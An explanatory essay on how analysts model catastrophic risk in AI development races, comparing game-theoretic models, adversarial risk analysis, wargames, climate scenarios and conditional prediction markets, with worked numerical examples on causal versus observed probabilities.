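Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Below that number, the expected payoff to a firm is positive. In an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the shared loss cancels here too and the firm may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", where firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting to lose value. It proposes private liability as a deterrent. Well-designed liability would give the firm that deploys an unsafe system a cost of its own, which would not cancel.

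In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. According to the Harris School's account, more resources can improve safety, especially when there are few firms, because developers then have enough for both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk of doom in a concentrated market.

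An earlier model by one of the three shows how such a formula works. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets each player i choose how loosely to restrict its technology, written xᵢ. Beyond some unknown level, the technology causes a catastrophe. Two formulas replace the table:

P(catastrophe | everyone's choices) = F(largest x)

P(i wins | everyone's choices, no catastrophe) = xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

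F never decreases as the technology gets looser. The number α measures how decisive an advantage is. If three players choose looseness levels of 2, 1 and 1, the loosest player wins with a probability of 50% when α = 1 and 80% when α = 3. The catastrophe probability is F(2) in both cases, and the two careful players don't affect it.

A player that is more careful than the loosest one can therefore relax its restrictions and improve its odds of winning without adding any risk, so in equilibrium all players are equally loose. Only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels of looseness can last. If α is high enough, all players drop their restrictions entirely, even if they value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe.

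Polborn concludes that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes everybody more careful, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. The two models differ in that restrictions carry no direct penalty in Polborn's earlier one, whereas safety and speed compete for the same resources in the later one.

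Polborn's result also depends on the size of the prize. With a catastrophe counted as a loss of 1 and the most reckless player's prize as π, the pressure to be reckless in Polborn's equilibrium condition is

α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)).

With α = 1 and π = 0.5, this falls from 0.100 for two players to 0.095 for three. With π = 10, it rises from 0.42 to 0.51. Two players are worse than three only if π is below 1, meaning the prize is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. Polborn mentions that the prize must be relatively small, but the abstract omits this condition.

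### Adding up each developer's danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops the assumption that one system determines the risk. Each AI developer, or lab, creates a hazard of its own, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them had at stake. A hazard is a rate: the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan's formula for it is

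hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and k multiplied by speed is the danger of training stronger ones. S is accumulated safety knowledge. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces every later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

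In Gan's main case, three labs racing at full speed create a 75% probability of catastrophe. Each contributes a third of the total hazard, which on its own would give a 37% probability. If one lab added no hazard and the others carried on as before, the probability would fall only to about 60%. Gan finds that when one lab holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

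Under such a common rule, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. The period Gan models, in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, would last 69 months instead of 18. These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says they are not estimates. He then adjusted how strongly the contest rewards speed until racing labs chose to put half of their computing power into research. The model therefore assumes how fast labs race and derives how much slower they would go under a common rule.

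Gan also tries to split the extra risk between two causes, the contest for the prize and the labs' disregard for the harm they do to each other. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between the risk under racing and the risk under coordination. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest's share is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The two effects interact, as they do for the two governments in the running example, so no single figure gives the contest's contribution.

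### Replacing the history with a distance

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any moment. The current risk, or hazard, depends only on the distance between the more advanced firm's capability and a safety threshold, not on how the firms got there. The threshold rises at a steady rate as research and institutions improve. The hazard is zero when the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive and never falls as the distance grows.

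Firms can therefore avoid all risk by keeping level with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Whether they do so depends on how dangerous the alternative is. At low hazard, both firms race. At intermediate hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high hazard only pacing is. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, two tied firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing forever when it is at least

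(1 − g)(α − β).

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. (This α is unrelated to Polborn's.) With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 per year, the cutoff is a hazard of 0.1, or an annual risk of just under 10%. Faster safety progress lowers the cutoff, since the firms then give up less growth by waiting.

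Firms in that model can stop and start again, but in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) stopping is permanent, and the danger ends only when both firms have stopped. When the risk is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop within a limited distance. If news of a stop travels very slowly, there can be an equilibrium in which the firms race forever and disaster is certain. The entries for risk and profit can be identical in the two cases, so better monitoring changes the outcome without changing the danger of any particular technology.

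### Assumptions and results compared

In most of these models, the modellers assume the conditional probabilities and derive the actors' choices. When the choices are continuous, the modellers also derive the probability of disaster in equilibrium, though it depends on the formula they assume.

| Model | Entries assumed | Results derived | How a further racer changes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | chances of being first, payoffs, shared cost | when countries accelerate | not at all once one accelerates |
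| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | the winner's chance of losing control, payoffs | the threshold for a stable pause | not at all once one builds |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | disaster risk given the winner's safety, enmity | safety levels and disaster risk | by pushing the leader to cut safety |
| Polborn | risk given the loosest technology, odds of winning | how loose everyone is | directly, only if it is looser than all the others |
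| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | effects of speed and safety spending | how firms divide resources, risk of doom | by shifting resources towards speed |
| Gan | hazard formula, racing speed, risk at full speed | speed and risk under a common rule | by adding its own hazard and competitive pressure |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | hazard given the distance above safety, profits | when firms race or pace | directly, only if it moves the frontier |

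None of these models takes its conditional entries from data on past AI races. Abraham and colleagues use letters instead of numbers, and Gan's numbers come from a scenario. A result that holds for any values of the letters can still be informative, such as when a shared cost of any size cancels out. But the result holds only for the assumed pattern of rows. Adding a single cost for the second racer turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which one country holds back.

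## Should another actor's choice be a probability, a decision or an assumption?

The eight-row table for governments A and B and developer C gives the risk of an accident once all three have chosen, but nothing in it shows how they choose. Game models fill that gap by assuming that each actor pursues a payoff. A modeller has three other options:

| Treatment of choices | What the modeller has to supply | What comes out |
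|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | a probability for every choice combination | one overall risk |
| Equilibrium | each actor's payoffs, and what it knows when it chooses | one or more predicted combinations |
| Model of the actor's reasoning | distributions over its payoffs and beliefs, and a rule for how it decides | a probability for each of its choices |
| No probabilities | a clear definition of each choice | a separate risk for each row |

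The best treatment depends partly on who is using the table. Government A doesn't need a probability that it will go fast, because that is what it is deciding, but it does need some view of what B and C will do. An outside forecaster needs a view of what all three will do.

### Averaging over the choices

Suppose a forecaster gives each government a 60% chance of going fast and C a 70% chance. If the choices are independent, meaning that learning one doesn't change the forecaster's probabilities for the others, the probability of a combination is the product of the individual probabilities. For example, the probability that both governments go fast is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

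Now suppose that the governments tend to match each other. Each still has a 60% chance of going fast, but both do so with probability 50%, exactly one with 20% and neither with 30%. The accident risks below already average over C's choice:

| Governments going fast | Accident risk | Weight if independent | Weight if they tend to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 9.0% | 16% | 30% |
| exactly one | 13.3% | 48% | 20% |
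| both | 30.5% | 36% | 50% |
| Overall risk | | 18.8% | 20.6% |

The overall risk rises by 1.8 percentage points even though no individual probability has changed. Matching moves weight from the middle row to the other two in equal parts. This raises the overall risk because the second fast government adds 17.2 points of risk and the first adds only 4.3. If each added the same amount, matching would not change the overall risk.

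If each government has a 60% chance of going fast and C is still independent, the overall risk can be anywhere from 16.7% to 21.9%. It is lowest if the governments go fast together as rarely as those chances allow, and highest if they always make the same choice. Game models can help indicate which end is closer, since a coordination game favours matching choices and chicken favours opposite ones. A shared cause, such as a breakthrough that alarms both governments, would also make matching choices more likely.

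Assuming that actors choose independently is appealing because it requires far fewer probabilities. Three actors with two options each need three probabilities if they choose independently, compared with seven if they don't. For five actors with three options each, the numbers are 10 and 242.

### The dispute over terrorists' choices

The US Department of Homeland Security assigned fixed probabilities to other people's choices in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and recommended that nobody base decisions on it until the department corrected it.

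The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of an attack and has a probability on every branch. The review's chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* lists 17 stages, from how often a group attempts attacks to whether anyone detects the release. Terrorists make the choice at 12 of them. For instance, they pick one of eight kinds of target and one of 28 biological agents. The tree has more than a billion paths. The model treated these choices as random events, with odds that came from experts, and it treated American countermeasures the same way.

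The Council objected that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In the 2006 model, the probability of a terrorist's choice did not depend on how much damage the attack would do. But terrorists look for targets where an attack would do a lot of damage, and they watch what the defender is doing. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against anthrax, a tree with fixed probabilities shows less risk from anthrax and no change anywhere else. But a terrorist who hears about the stockpile might switch to another agent.

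In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the Council suggested several replacements. One keeps the tree but turns each terrorist branch into a decision, and the model picks the option with the highest expected damage. In another, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the harm with what it has already bought. The Council called this approach very conservative because it prepares for the worst attack available. It also acknowledged that an attacker with other aims would do less damage than the model predicts.

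The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. Others defended the original method. The commentary *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk* argues that probabilistic risk analysis is useful for quantifying terrorism risk, but it counts decision trees and influence diagrams as forms of it. Since the Council also recommended decision trees, part of the disagreement was about which methods the term "probabilistic risk analysis" covers.

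In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues calculated risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what we currently know, and that in this respect terrorism is not fundamentally different from a natural hazard or an engineering failure.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, challenged that claim with small examples in which the attacker, unlike an earthquake, can respond to the risk assessment. Suppose the defender ranks five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking and always picks the third. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening, so the ranking is self-defeating. If the attacker instead tries whichever attack the defender rates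 most likely to succeed, the ranking is self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

A longer example shows that secrecy doesn't solve the problem. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's better option, so the defender is inclined to protect heavily against B.

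But the attacker may be able to do some research first. If research shows whether B will work, the attacker uses B when the answer is yes (60%) and falls back on A when it is no (40%). The attacker might also be able to check both plans, in which case Brown and Cox assume it prefers A whenever A works. Their numbers imply these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out | Chance it tries A | Chance it tries B | Deaths if B has heavy protection | Deaths if both have light protection |
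|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| whether B works | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| whether each plan works | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting heavily against B is the better policy only if the attacker can learn nothing useful. A defender who doesn't know which line applies can choose the policy with the least bad worst case, which here is light protection against both plans. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of hedging, known as robust optimisation, over relying on a single probability of attack.

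They also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can check both plans, because the attacker then sometimes gives up. That doesn't follow from their numbers. The chance of an attempt falls from 100% to 72%, but the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, because the attacker no longer tries a plan that fails.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. In their invented example, 46% of type A attacks had succeeded and only 11% of type B, so type A looks like the greater weakness. The attackers know that their elite members carried out most of the type A attacks. Elite members succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary members succeed 5% of the time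 with A and 10% with B. Strengthening the defences against A would therefore push both groups towards B, which works better for both.

Ezell also complained that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work for a real terrorism assessment. Brown and Cox are right that one counterexample can refute a general claim. But a counterexample doesn't show how often fixed probabilities mislead in practice, and their examples give the attacker very convenient information.

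Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting for the claim that experts' probabilities for the actions of other countries and leaders tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell points to a Pentagon crisis-warning programme with a standard of 80% accuracy, but Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of it which found that a naive model could come close to that standard largely by predicting that things would stay as they were. Such a model misses the start of every new conflict. Similarly, a forecaster who always expected governments to keep their current AI policies might have a good record but miss the moment when one of them starts to race.

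The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. In the attack example, an analyst who asks what the attacker might find out can work out the 60% and 40% in the second line, which are ordinary probabilities. The mistake was to assign a probability of 100% to the attacker's apparent best option without asking that question. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) treated terrorists' choices both as the defender's uncertainties and as the attacker's decisions, using the same example of screening shipping containers for radiological material.

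### Whose decision depends on whose?

An equilibrium model makes every choice an output, as the Council wanted, but it needs a lot of information. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) list common criticisms in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*. The standard version assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and beliefs, and that they all know this, which is unrealistic when rivals hide information. People in experiments often don't behave as the theory prescribes. A game can also have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them.

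The first section's game, in which C stays cautious, has that last problem. In two equilibria, exactly one government goes fast, but nothing in the game determines which one. If each expects the other to give way, both go fast and the risk is 20%. In a third equilibrium, each government chooses at random, going fast with probability 62.5%, and the overall risk is about 11.4%.

Multi-agent influence diagrams help show where such problems come from. They are Bayesian networks with decision and payoff nodes added for each person. Koller and Milch, who introduced the diagrams with the story of Alice, Bob and the tree, say that one decision relies strategically on another if the person making the first needs to know the rule behind the second to find the best rule for their own.

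Their test uses only the arrows. To check whether Bob's decision relies on Alice's, the modeller imagines an extra node that points into Alice's decision and determines which rule she follows. The modeller then checks whether Bob could learn anything from that node about the payoffs his decision affects, given what he already knows and what he chooses. He can't, because Alice's poison affects the tree only by making it sick, and Bob can see whether the tree is sick. Alice's decision to poison the tree does rely on Bob's, since a tree doctor might save it. The modeller can therefore work out Bob's best rule first and then Alice's.

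If governments A and B choose without seeing each other's choice, each decision relies on the other. The modeller has to solve them together, and such a game can have several equilibria; this one has three. If B sees A's choice before it moves, the model gains an arrow from A's decision to B's. B no longer needs to know A's rule, because it sees what A did. B's best reply is still to do the opposite of A. A can therefore expect a payoff of 10 − 7 = 3 from going fast and −10 − 7 = −17 from staying cautious, so the model now gives a single prediction, that A goes fast and B stays cautious.

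The test doesn't require probabilities or payoffs, so a modeller can run it before asking experts for any. If it shows no reliance, the modeller can ignore the other actor's rule at that point. If it shows reliance, the rule matters for some probabilities and payoffs, though not necessarily for the ones in the model.

Hammond and colleagues extend this in their work on causal games by adding a node for each decision rule and for each chance node's table, with arrows that show which rules respond to which others. In the running example, the governments' rules respond to the accident table, which is why lowering the risk when both governments are fast from 20% to 12% raised the predicted accident risk in the first section. A prediction in a causal game is relative to a set of outcomes that are rational for the agents, so a question about the accident risk can have more than one answer.

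If an analyst doesn't trust the payoffs, *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) suggests reporting, alongside the equilibrium risk, the risk if the opponent does the most harmful thing it can. Calculating this worst-case risk requires no knowledge of the opponent's incentives. With A fast and C cautious, it is 20%, compared with 7% in equilibrium. It is probably too pessimistic as a forecast for a rival government, since the rival would suffer from the accident too.

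### Working out an opponent's choice

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks developed, takes the side of one actor and treats everyone else's choices as uncertain. It differs from the 2006 bioterrorism assessment in how it gets the probabilities. Suppose an analyst is advising government A about government B. The procedure is as follows:

1. Describe B's decision as B sees it, including its options, its payoffs and what it expects A to do.
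2. Put a probability distribution on every part of that description that A doesn't know.
3. Draw one value from each distribution and find the option that is best for B with those values.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws in which B does best by going fast is the probability that B goes fast.
5. Find A's best option given that probability.

In the running example with C cautious, a government gains g if it is the only fast one and loses g if it is the only cautious one. B loses 100 if there is an accident, and it assigns probability r to A going fast. If B goes fast, the accident risk rises by 5 percentage points when A is cautious and by 13 when A is fast. Going fast therefore adds 5 + 8r to B's expected loss from an accident, so B goes fast if g is larger than 5 + 8r.

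A doesn't know g or r. Suppose its analyst considers every value of g from 0 to 20 equally likely, and every value of r from 0 to 100%. Three draws might look like this:

| g | r | Expected cost of going fast | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 9.0 | fast |
| 7 | 90% | 12.2 | cautious |
| 6 | 10% | 5.8 | fast |

Over many draws, B goes fast about 55% of the time. If A's own g is 10, A expects to lose 9.65 by going fast and 10.25 by staying cautious, so it narrowly prefers to go fast. The accident risk is then about 14.2%, twice the 7% in the equilibrium where A is the only fast government. The equilibrium calculation assumed that A could count on B to stay cautious.

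The 55% depends heavily on what B expects. B goes fast in 75% of draws if it is sure that A will be cautious, but in only 35% if it is sure that A will be fast. So A could try to model how B predicts A, which may require a guess about how B thinks A predicts B. Theorists call this level-k thinking, where k is the number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't reason about its opponent, and a level-1 player assumes that its opponent is level-0. Banks and colleagues say that people rarely go beyond the second level outside highly structured games such as chess. They advise stopping when there is no more information to use.

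Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty that a single estimate for B would combine. The first is about what happens once everyone has chosen, which the rows of the accident table already cover. The second is about B's payoffs and beliefs, here g and r. The third is about how B makes decisions. B may not compare payoffs as the model assumes, so an analyst can mix several accounts of its behaviour. Suppose A gives a 50% chance to the model above and a 50% chance to B simply following habit and going fast 80% of the time. The combined probability that B goes fast is 67.5%. A should stay cautious when that probability is above 62.5%, so this doubt about B's reasoning is enough to change A's decision.

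An analyst often needs to know only whether the probability is above or below such a threshold. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua consider whether the US government should put undercover marshals on flights. In their example, a hijacking attempt has a 10% chance of success with marshals on board and an 80% chance without them. The government values a flight without an attack at 100, or 80 if it paid for marshals. Given the other values in the example, marshals are worthwhile if the probability of an attempt is above about 31%. Rios and Rios Insua allow for two kinds of attacker and consider only one of them capable of working through the government's side of the problem.

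The method's drawback is that every distribution in the second step comes from somebody's judgement, so the analyst has replaced one hard question ("how likely is B to go fast?") with several others. These may be easier for an expert on B's politics to answer, and other people can dispute them one at a time. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) reduces the task to two uncertain quantities in a simple case, where the adversary acts if its chance of success is above a threshold set by what it stands to gain and lose. With several opponents, the analyst needs a distribution over all their joint choices. Banks and colleagues suggest assuming that the opponents' actions are conditionally independent to save computing time, but in the running example assuming independence lowered the estimate of overall risk by almost two points.

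When a defender moves first and an attacker sees the move, adversarial risk analysis gives the same answer as a standard game in which the attacker has private information. In that case, its contribution is a procedure for obtaining the numbers. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) found that the method gave an advantage to a traveller choosing a route past an opponent, though in its simplified setting the opponent knew every payoff and cost. A rival government is unlikely to know as much about AI, and its own analysts may disagree about what it wants.

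### What wargames can add

Analysts can also learn how an actor might choose by asking people to play it. In a wargame, participants take the roles of governments, armed forces or companies and respond to a scenario as it unfolds. The National Research Council recommended a version called red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. The Council described this as a fairly inexpensive way for decision makers to discover what they have overlooked about an opponent, but noted that it reveals vulnerabilities and doesn't directly show how to divide money between defences.

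Wargames can reveal options missing from a conditional table. If players representing government B keep trying to sabotage A's data centres, a table with only "cautious" and "fast" rows needs another for sabotage. Wargames can also test whether a change in circumstances changes behaviour, if the organisers randomly assign similar teams to different versions of the scenario.

Games are much weaker evidence for the probability of a choice. If 12 of 20 teams playing B go fast, a conventional 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 39% to 78%, and that rate is only how often teams like these go fast in this game. The players aren't the leaders they represent, they know that no one will die, and the organisers wrote the scenario to provoke a difficult decision. Players may also interpret the same scenario differently, as they did in RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercises, so a count of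 their choices would partly reflect those differences.

Language models could supply thousands of repetitions, and *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they behave like people. The first version of the study compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed considerably overall but differed significantly in particular actions. Simulated players described as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths behaved much like the others, and their discussions were unrealistically harmonious. The models in that study are long out of date, so its results are weak evidence of how closely current models would match human players. With any model, ten thousand simulated games can give a precise estimate of how often the model goes fast, but they don't guarantee that a government would do the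 same.

### Leaving the choices as assumptions

Some researchers think it is better not to put probabilities on human choices, and climate scientists had a well-known argument about this. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, but didn't give any of them a probability.

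The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001). He argued that policymakers have to weigh how likely a dangerous level of warming is, and that if experts don't give probabilities, people who know less will make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001) that the natural sciences get probabilities from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, which social developments don't offer. Future emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made. Grübler and Nakicenovic warned that Schneider's approach could hide this uncertainty behind numbers that merely looked like expert knowledge.

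The eight rows for A, B and C illustrate Schneider's worry about readers. A reader who sees the rows without probabilities might treat them as equally likely, which gives an overall risk of 14.4%. If the table instead grouped the rows by the number of fast actors (none, one, two or three), weighting the four groups equally would give 15.8%. In both cases, the weights come from the table's layout and reflect nothing about the actors.

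The case for refusing to assign a probability is stronger when the readers are also the actors. If a respected forecast gives government B an 80% chance of racing, government A may race in response, and B may then feel that it has no choice. Brown and Cox described the same kind of self-fulfilling estimate for terrorists. A table with a row for each possible choice still influences its readers, but it leaves open what they will do. Grübler and Nakicenovic's other argument, about the lack of repeated experiments, is less convincing, because it would also rule out probabilities for many events that people have to plan for. The lack of a track record is a reason to use wide ranges and show how the result changes across them.

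C can make some decisions from the table's rows alone, without predicting what governments A and B will do. If C cares only about avoiding an accident, it should be cautious, because caution lowers the accident risk whatever the governments do. But suppose caution has drawbacks that C considers as bad as 12 percentage points of accident risk. Caution lowers the risk by more than that only when both governments go fast, so C should be cautious only if that is likely enough. With the 60% probabilities from the start of this section and independent choices, caution lowers the risk by an average of 11.3 points, so C should go fast. If the governments tend to make the same choice, the average is 12.3 points, so C should be cautious.

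## Is the risk given a choice the same as the effect of that choice?

When C weighed caution against speed, it assumed that its choice would cause the difference between two rows. That is right only if the rows give the effects of caution. But a forecaster might have filled in the "cautious" rows by asking what tends to happen when developers are cautious. Part of the difference would then come from whatever makes developers cautious.

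### Observing a choice and setting it

*Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* uses stained fingers to illustrate the problem. Smoking stains people's fingers and causes lung cancer, so a doctor can predict cancer risk from the stains, but scrubbing them off would not lower the risk.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(cancer | stained) is the probability of cancer among people whose fingers happen to be stained. P(cancer | do(stained)) is the probability of cancer if somebody stains people's fingers. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention.

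Here is an invented AI example, separate from the eight-row table. AI systems show alarming behaviour with probability 30%. Developers are cautious with probability 80% if they see such an alarm and 20% if they don't. In 5,000 imagined histories, the average results would be:

| Alarm | Developers | Histories | Accidents | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | cautious | 1,200 | 240 | 20% |
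| yes | fast | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| no | cautious | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| no | fast | 2,800 | 140 | 5% |

Caution at least halves the risk whether or not there is an alarm. Yet accidents happen in 13.4% of the cautious histories (254 of 1,900) and 8.4% of the fast ones (260 of 3,100). Caution looks dangerous because 63% of the cautious histories have an alarm, compared with 10% of the fast ones.

To find the effect of caution, make the developers cautious in all 5,000 histories and leave the alarms as they are. There are then 300 accidents in the 1,500 histories with an alarm and 70 in the other 3,500, so the risk is 7.4%. If the developers are always fast, it is 15.5%. The same calculation as a formula is:

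P(accident | do(cautious)) = P(accident | cautious, alarm) × P(alarm) + P(accident | cautious, no alarm) × P(no alarm)

= 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 7.4%.

This is the adjustment formula for one common cause. The 13.4% is an average of the same two row risks, weighted by how common alarms are among cautious developers (63% and 37%) rather than overall (30% and 70%).

*Causality, mediation and time* describes an intervention as removing the arrow into the variable being set, while the rest of the diagram and its probabilities stay the same. A law that requires caution removes the arrow from the alarm to the developers' choice. The arrow from the alarm to the accident remains, because the systems are as dangerous as before.

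A forecaster who learns that developers have been cautious, and knows nothing about alarms, should estimate the risk at 13.4%. A policy adviser who is considering a law needs the risk if caution is required, 7.4%, and the risk if speed is required, 15.5%. If the adviser used the forecaster's figures, speed would look like the safer policy, and requiring it would raise the overall risk from 10.3% to 15.5%.

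A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake. Developers are cautious in 38% of histories, and using that share to average 7.4% and 15.5% would give an overall risk of 12.4%, which is too high. A developer that has already seen an alarm needs neither pair of figures, because it is choosing between risks of 20% and 40%.

### One actor's choice as evidence about the others

When a scenario has several actors, one actor's choice is also evidence about what the others know and will do. Suppose government A sees the same alarms as the developers, and each has an 80% chance of being cautious after an alarm and a 20% chance otherwise. A forecaster who doesn't know whether there was an alarm gives A a 38% chance of being cautious. The forecaster should raise that to 58% on learning that the developers are cautious, or lower it to 26% on learning that they are fast, even though neither actor influences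 the other. If a court makes the developers cautious for an unrelated reason, the figure for A stays at 38%, unless A reacts to the ruling itself.

This distinction matters for the two governments, A and B, that tended to match each other in the earlier forecast. Each had a 60% chance of going fast, and there was a 50% chance that both would. B therefore goes fast 83% of the time when A does and 25% of the time when A is cautious. The accident risk is 27.6% given that A goes fast and 10.1% given that A is cautious.

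If B matches A because it watches and copies A, those figures also give the effect of A's choice. But suppose the governments match because both react to the same breakthrough, which has no other effect on accidents. B's chance of going fast is then 60% whatever A chooses, and A raises the risk from 11.6% to 23.6% by going fast, an effect of 12 points instead of 17.5. The forecaster's probabilities for the two governments' choices are the same in both cases, so an adviser to A has to find out why the governments match.

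### Markets that forecast the results of decisions

One long-running argument about this problem concerns prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. In a conditional market, the organiser cancels the bets and returns the money unless a stated condition is met.

In *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, the economist Robin Hanson suggests using such markets to advise on decisions. One example compares the probability of war if the United States moves troops with the probability if it doesn't. Hanson calls government by this method "futarchy".

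In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objected in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional markets give P(outcome | choice), while a decision maker needs P(outcome | do(choice)). Suppose traders bet on the risk of nuclear war if Donald Trump sends the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting. But the order would also suggest that Trump was willing to take other risks, and the price would include those risks.

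*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, raised the objection before the essay did. It describes an imaginary US election in which the risk of a nuclear attack would be 2/7 if somebody put either candidate in office, but the risk given that a candidate is elected differs between the two.

Hanson accepts that the two probabilities can differ and calls the problem decision selection bias. His post *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which traders have only a rough idea of what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, but the decision-maker knows both values exactly. The company should dismiss the executive based on the traders' best information, yet the conditional price is higher for keeping them. Hanson chose the example as a worst case and argues that the problem is rare overall because it arises only when the decision uses information that the prices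 don't contain.

Letting the market make the decision does not always solve this, even though the decision then depends only on prices. Dynomight gives a counterexample with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When trading ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the bets on the other.

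Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for coin B. If other people discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and its buyers will get their money back. If B always lands heads, its buyers will win.

Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed. Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that B traded far above A before the announcement. By the close, the prices reflected the coins' real chances.

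Dynomight then proposed a version in which the bias lasts until the close. Each day, the organiser has a 1-in-30 chance of settling the market at once and a 1-in-30 chance of revealing the truth about B. Hanson agrees that both versions push B's price far too high before the truth comes out. He says the bias appears when prices form first, information arrives next and the decision comes last. In the second version, if B always has the higher price until the truth comes out, traders who care only about expected profit should pay about 74 cents for it. They would still pay 62 cents if B had only a 45% chance of being the all-heads coin, so an early close would select a coin far worse than A.

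Hanson proposes holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. He also recommends letting people with inside knowledge of the decision trade, and announcing the timing of decisions just before they happen. These remedies seem workable for a company that runs a market on its own decisions, but much less promising for AI policy, where developers have private test results and governments have secret intelligence. In a market on government B's choice, B's officials would have to trade on what they know about its plans, which B would presumably treat as a leak.

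### Random decisions and their cost

Random choice removes the bias because a coin flip carries no information about alarms or anyone's intentions. But the contracts must pay out only when a coin flip determines the choice. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the policy changes a market would otherwise have adopted, which does less harm than randomly adopting bad ones. A commenter asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the decision being random.

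In the alarm example, suppose a coin settles the developers' choice in 5% of histories, but the bets pay out in all of them. The risk given caution falls only from 13.4% to 13.0%, and the risk given speed rises only from 8.4% to 8.7%. The coin would have to settle the choice in about 38% of histories for the two risks to be equal. If the bets count only when the coin decides, the prices should be 7.4 cents for caution and 15.5 cents for speed, however rarely that happens.

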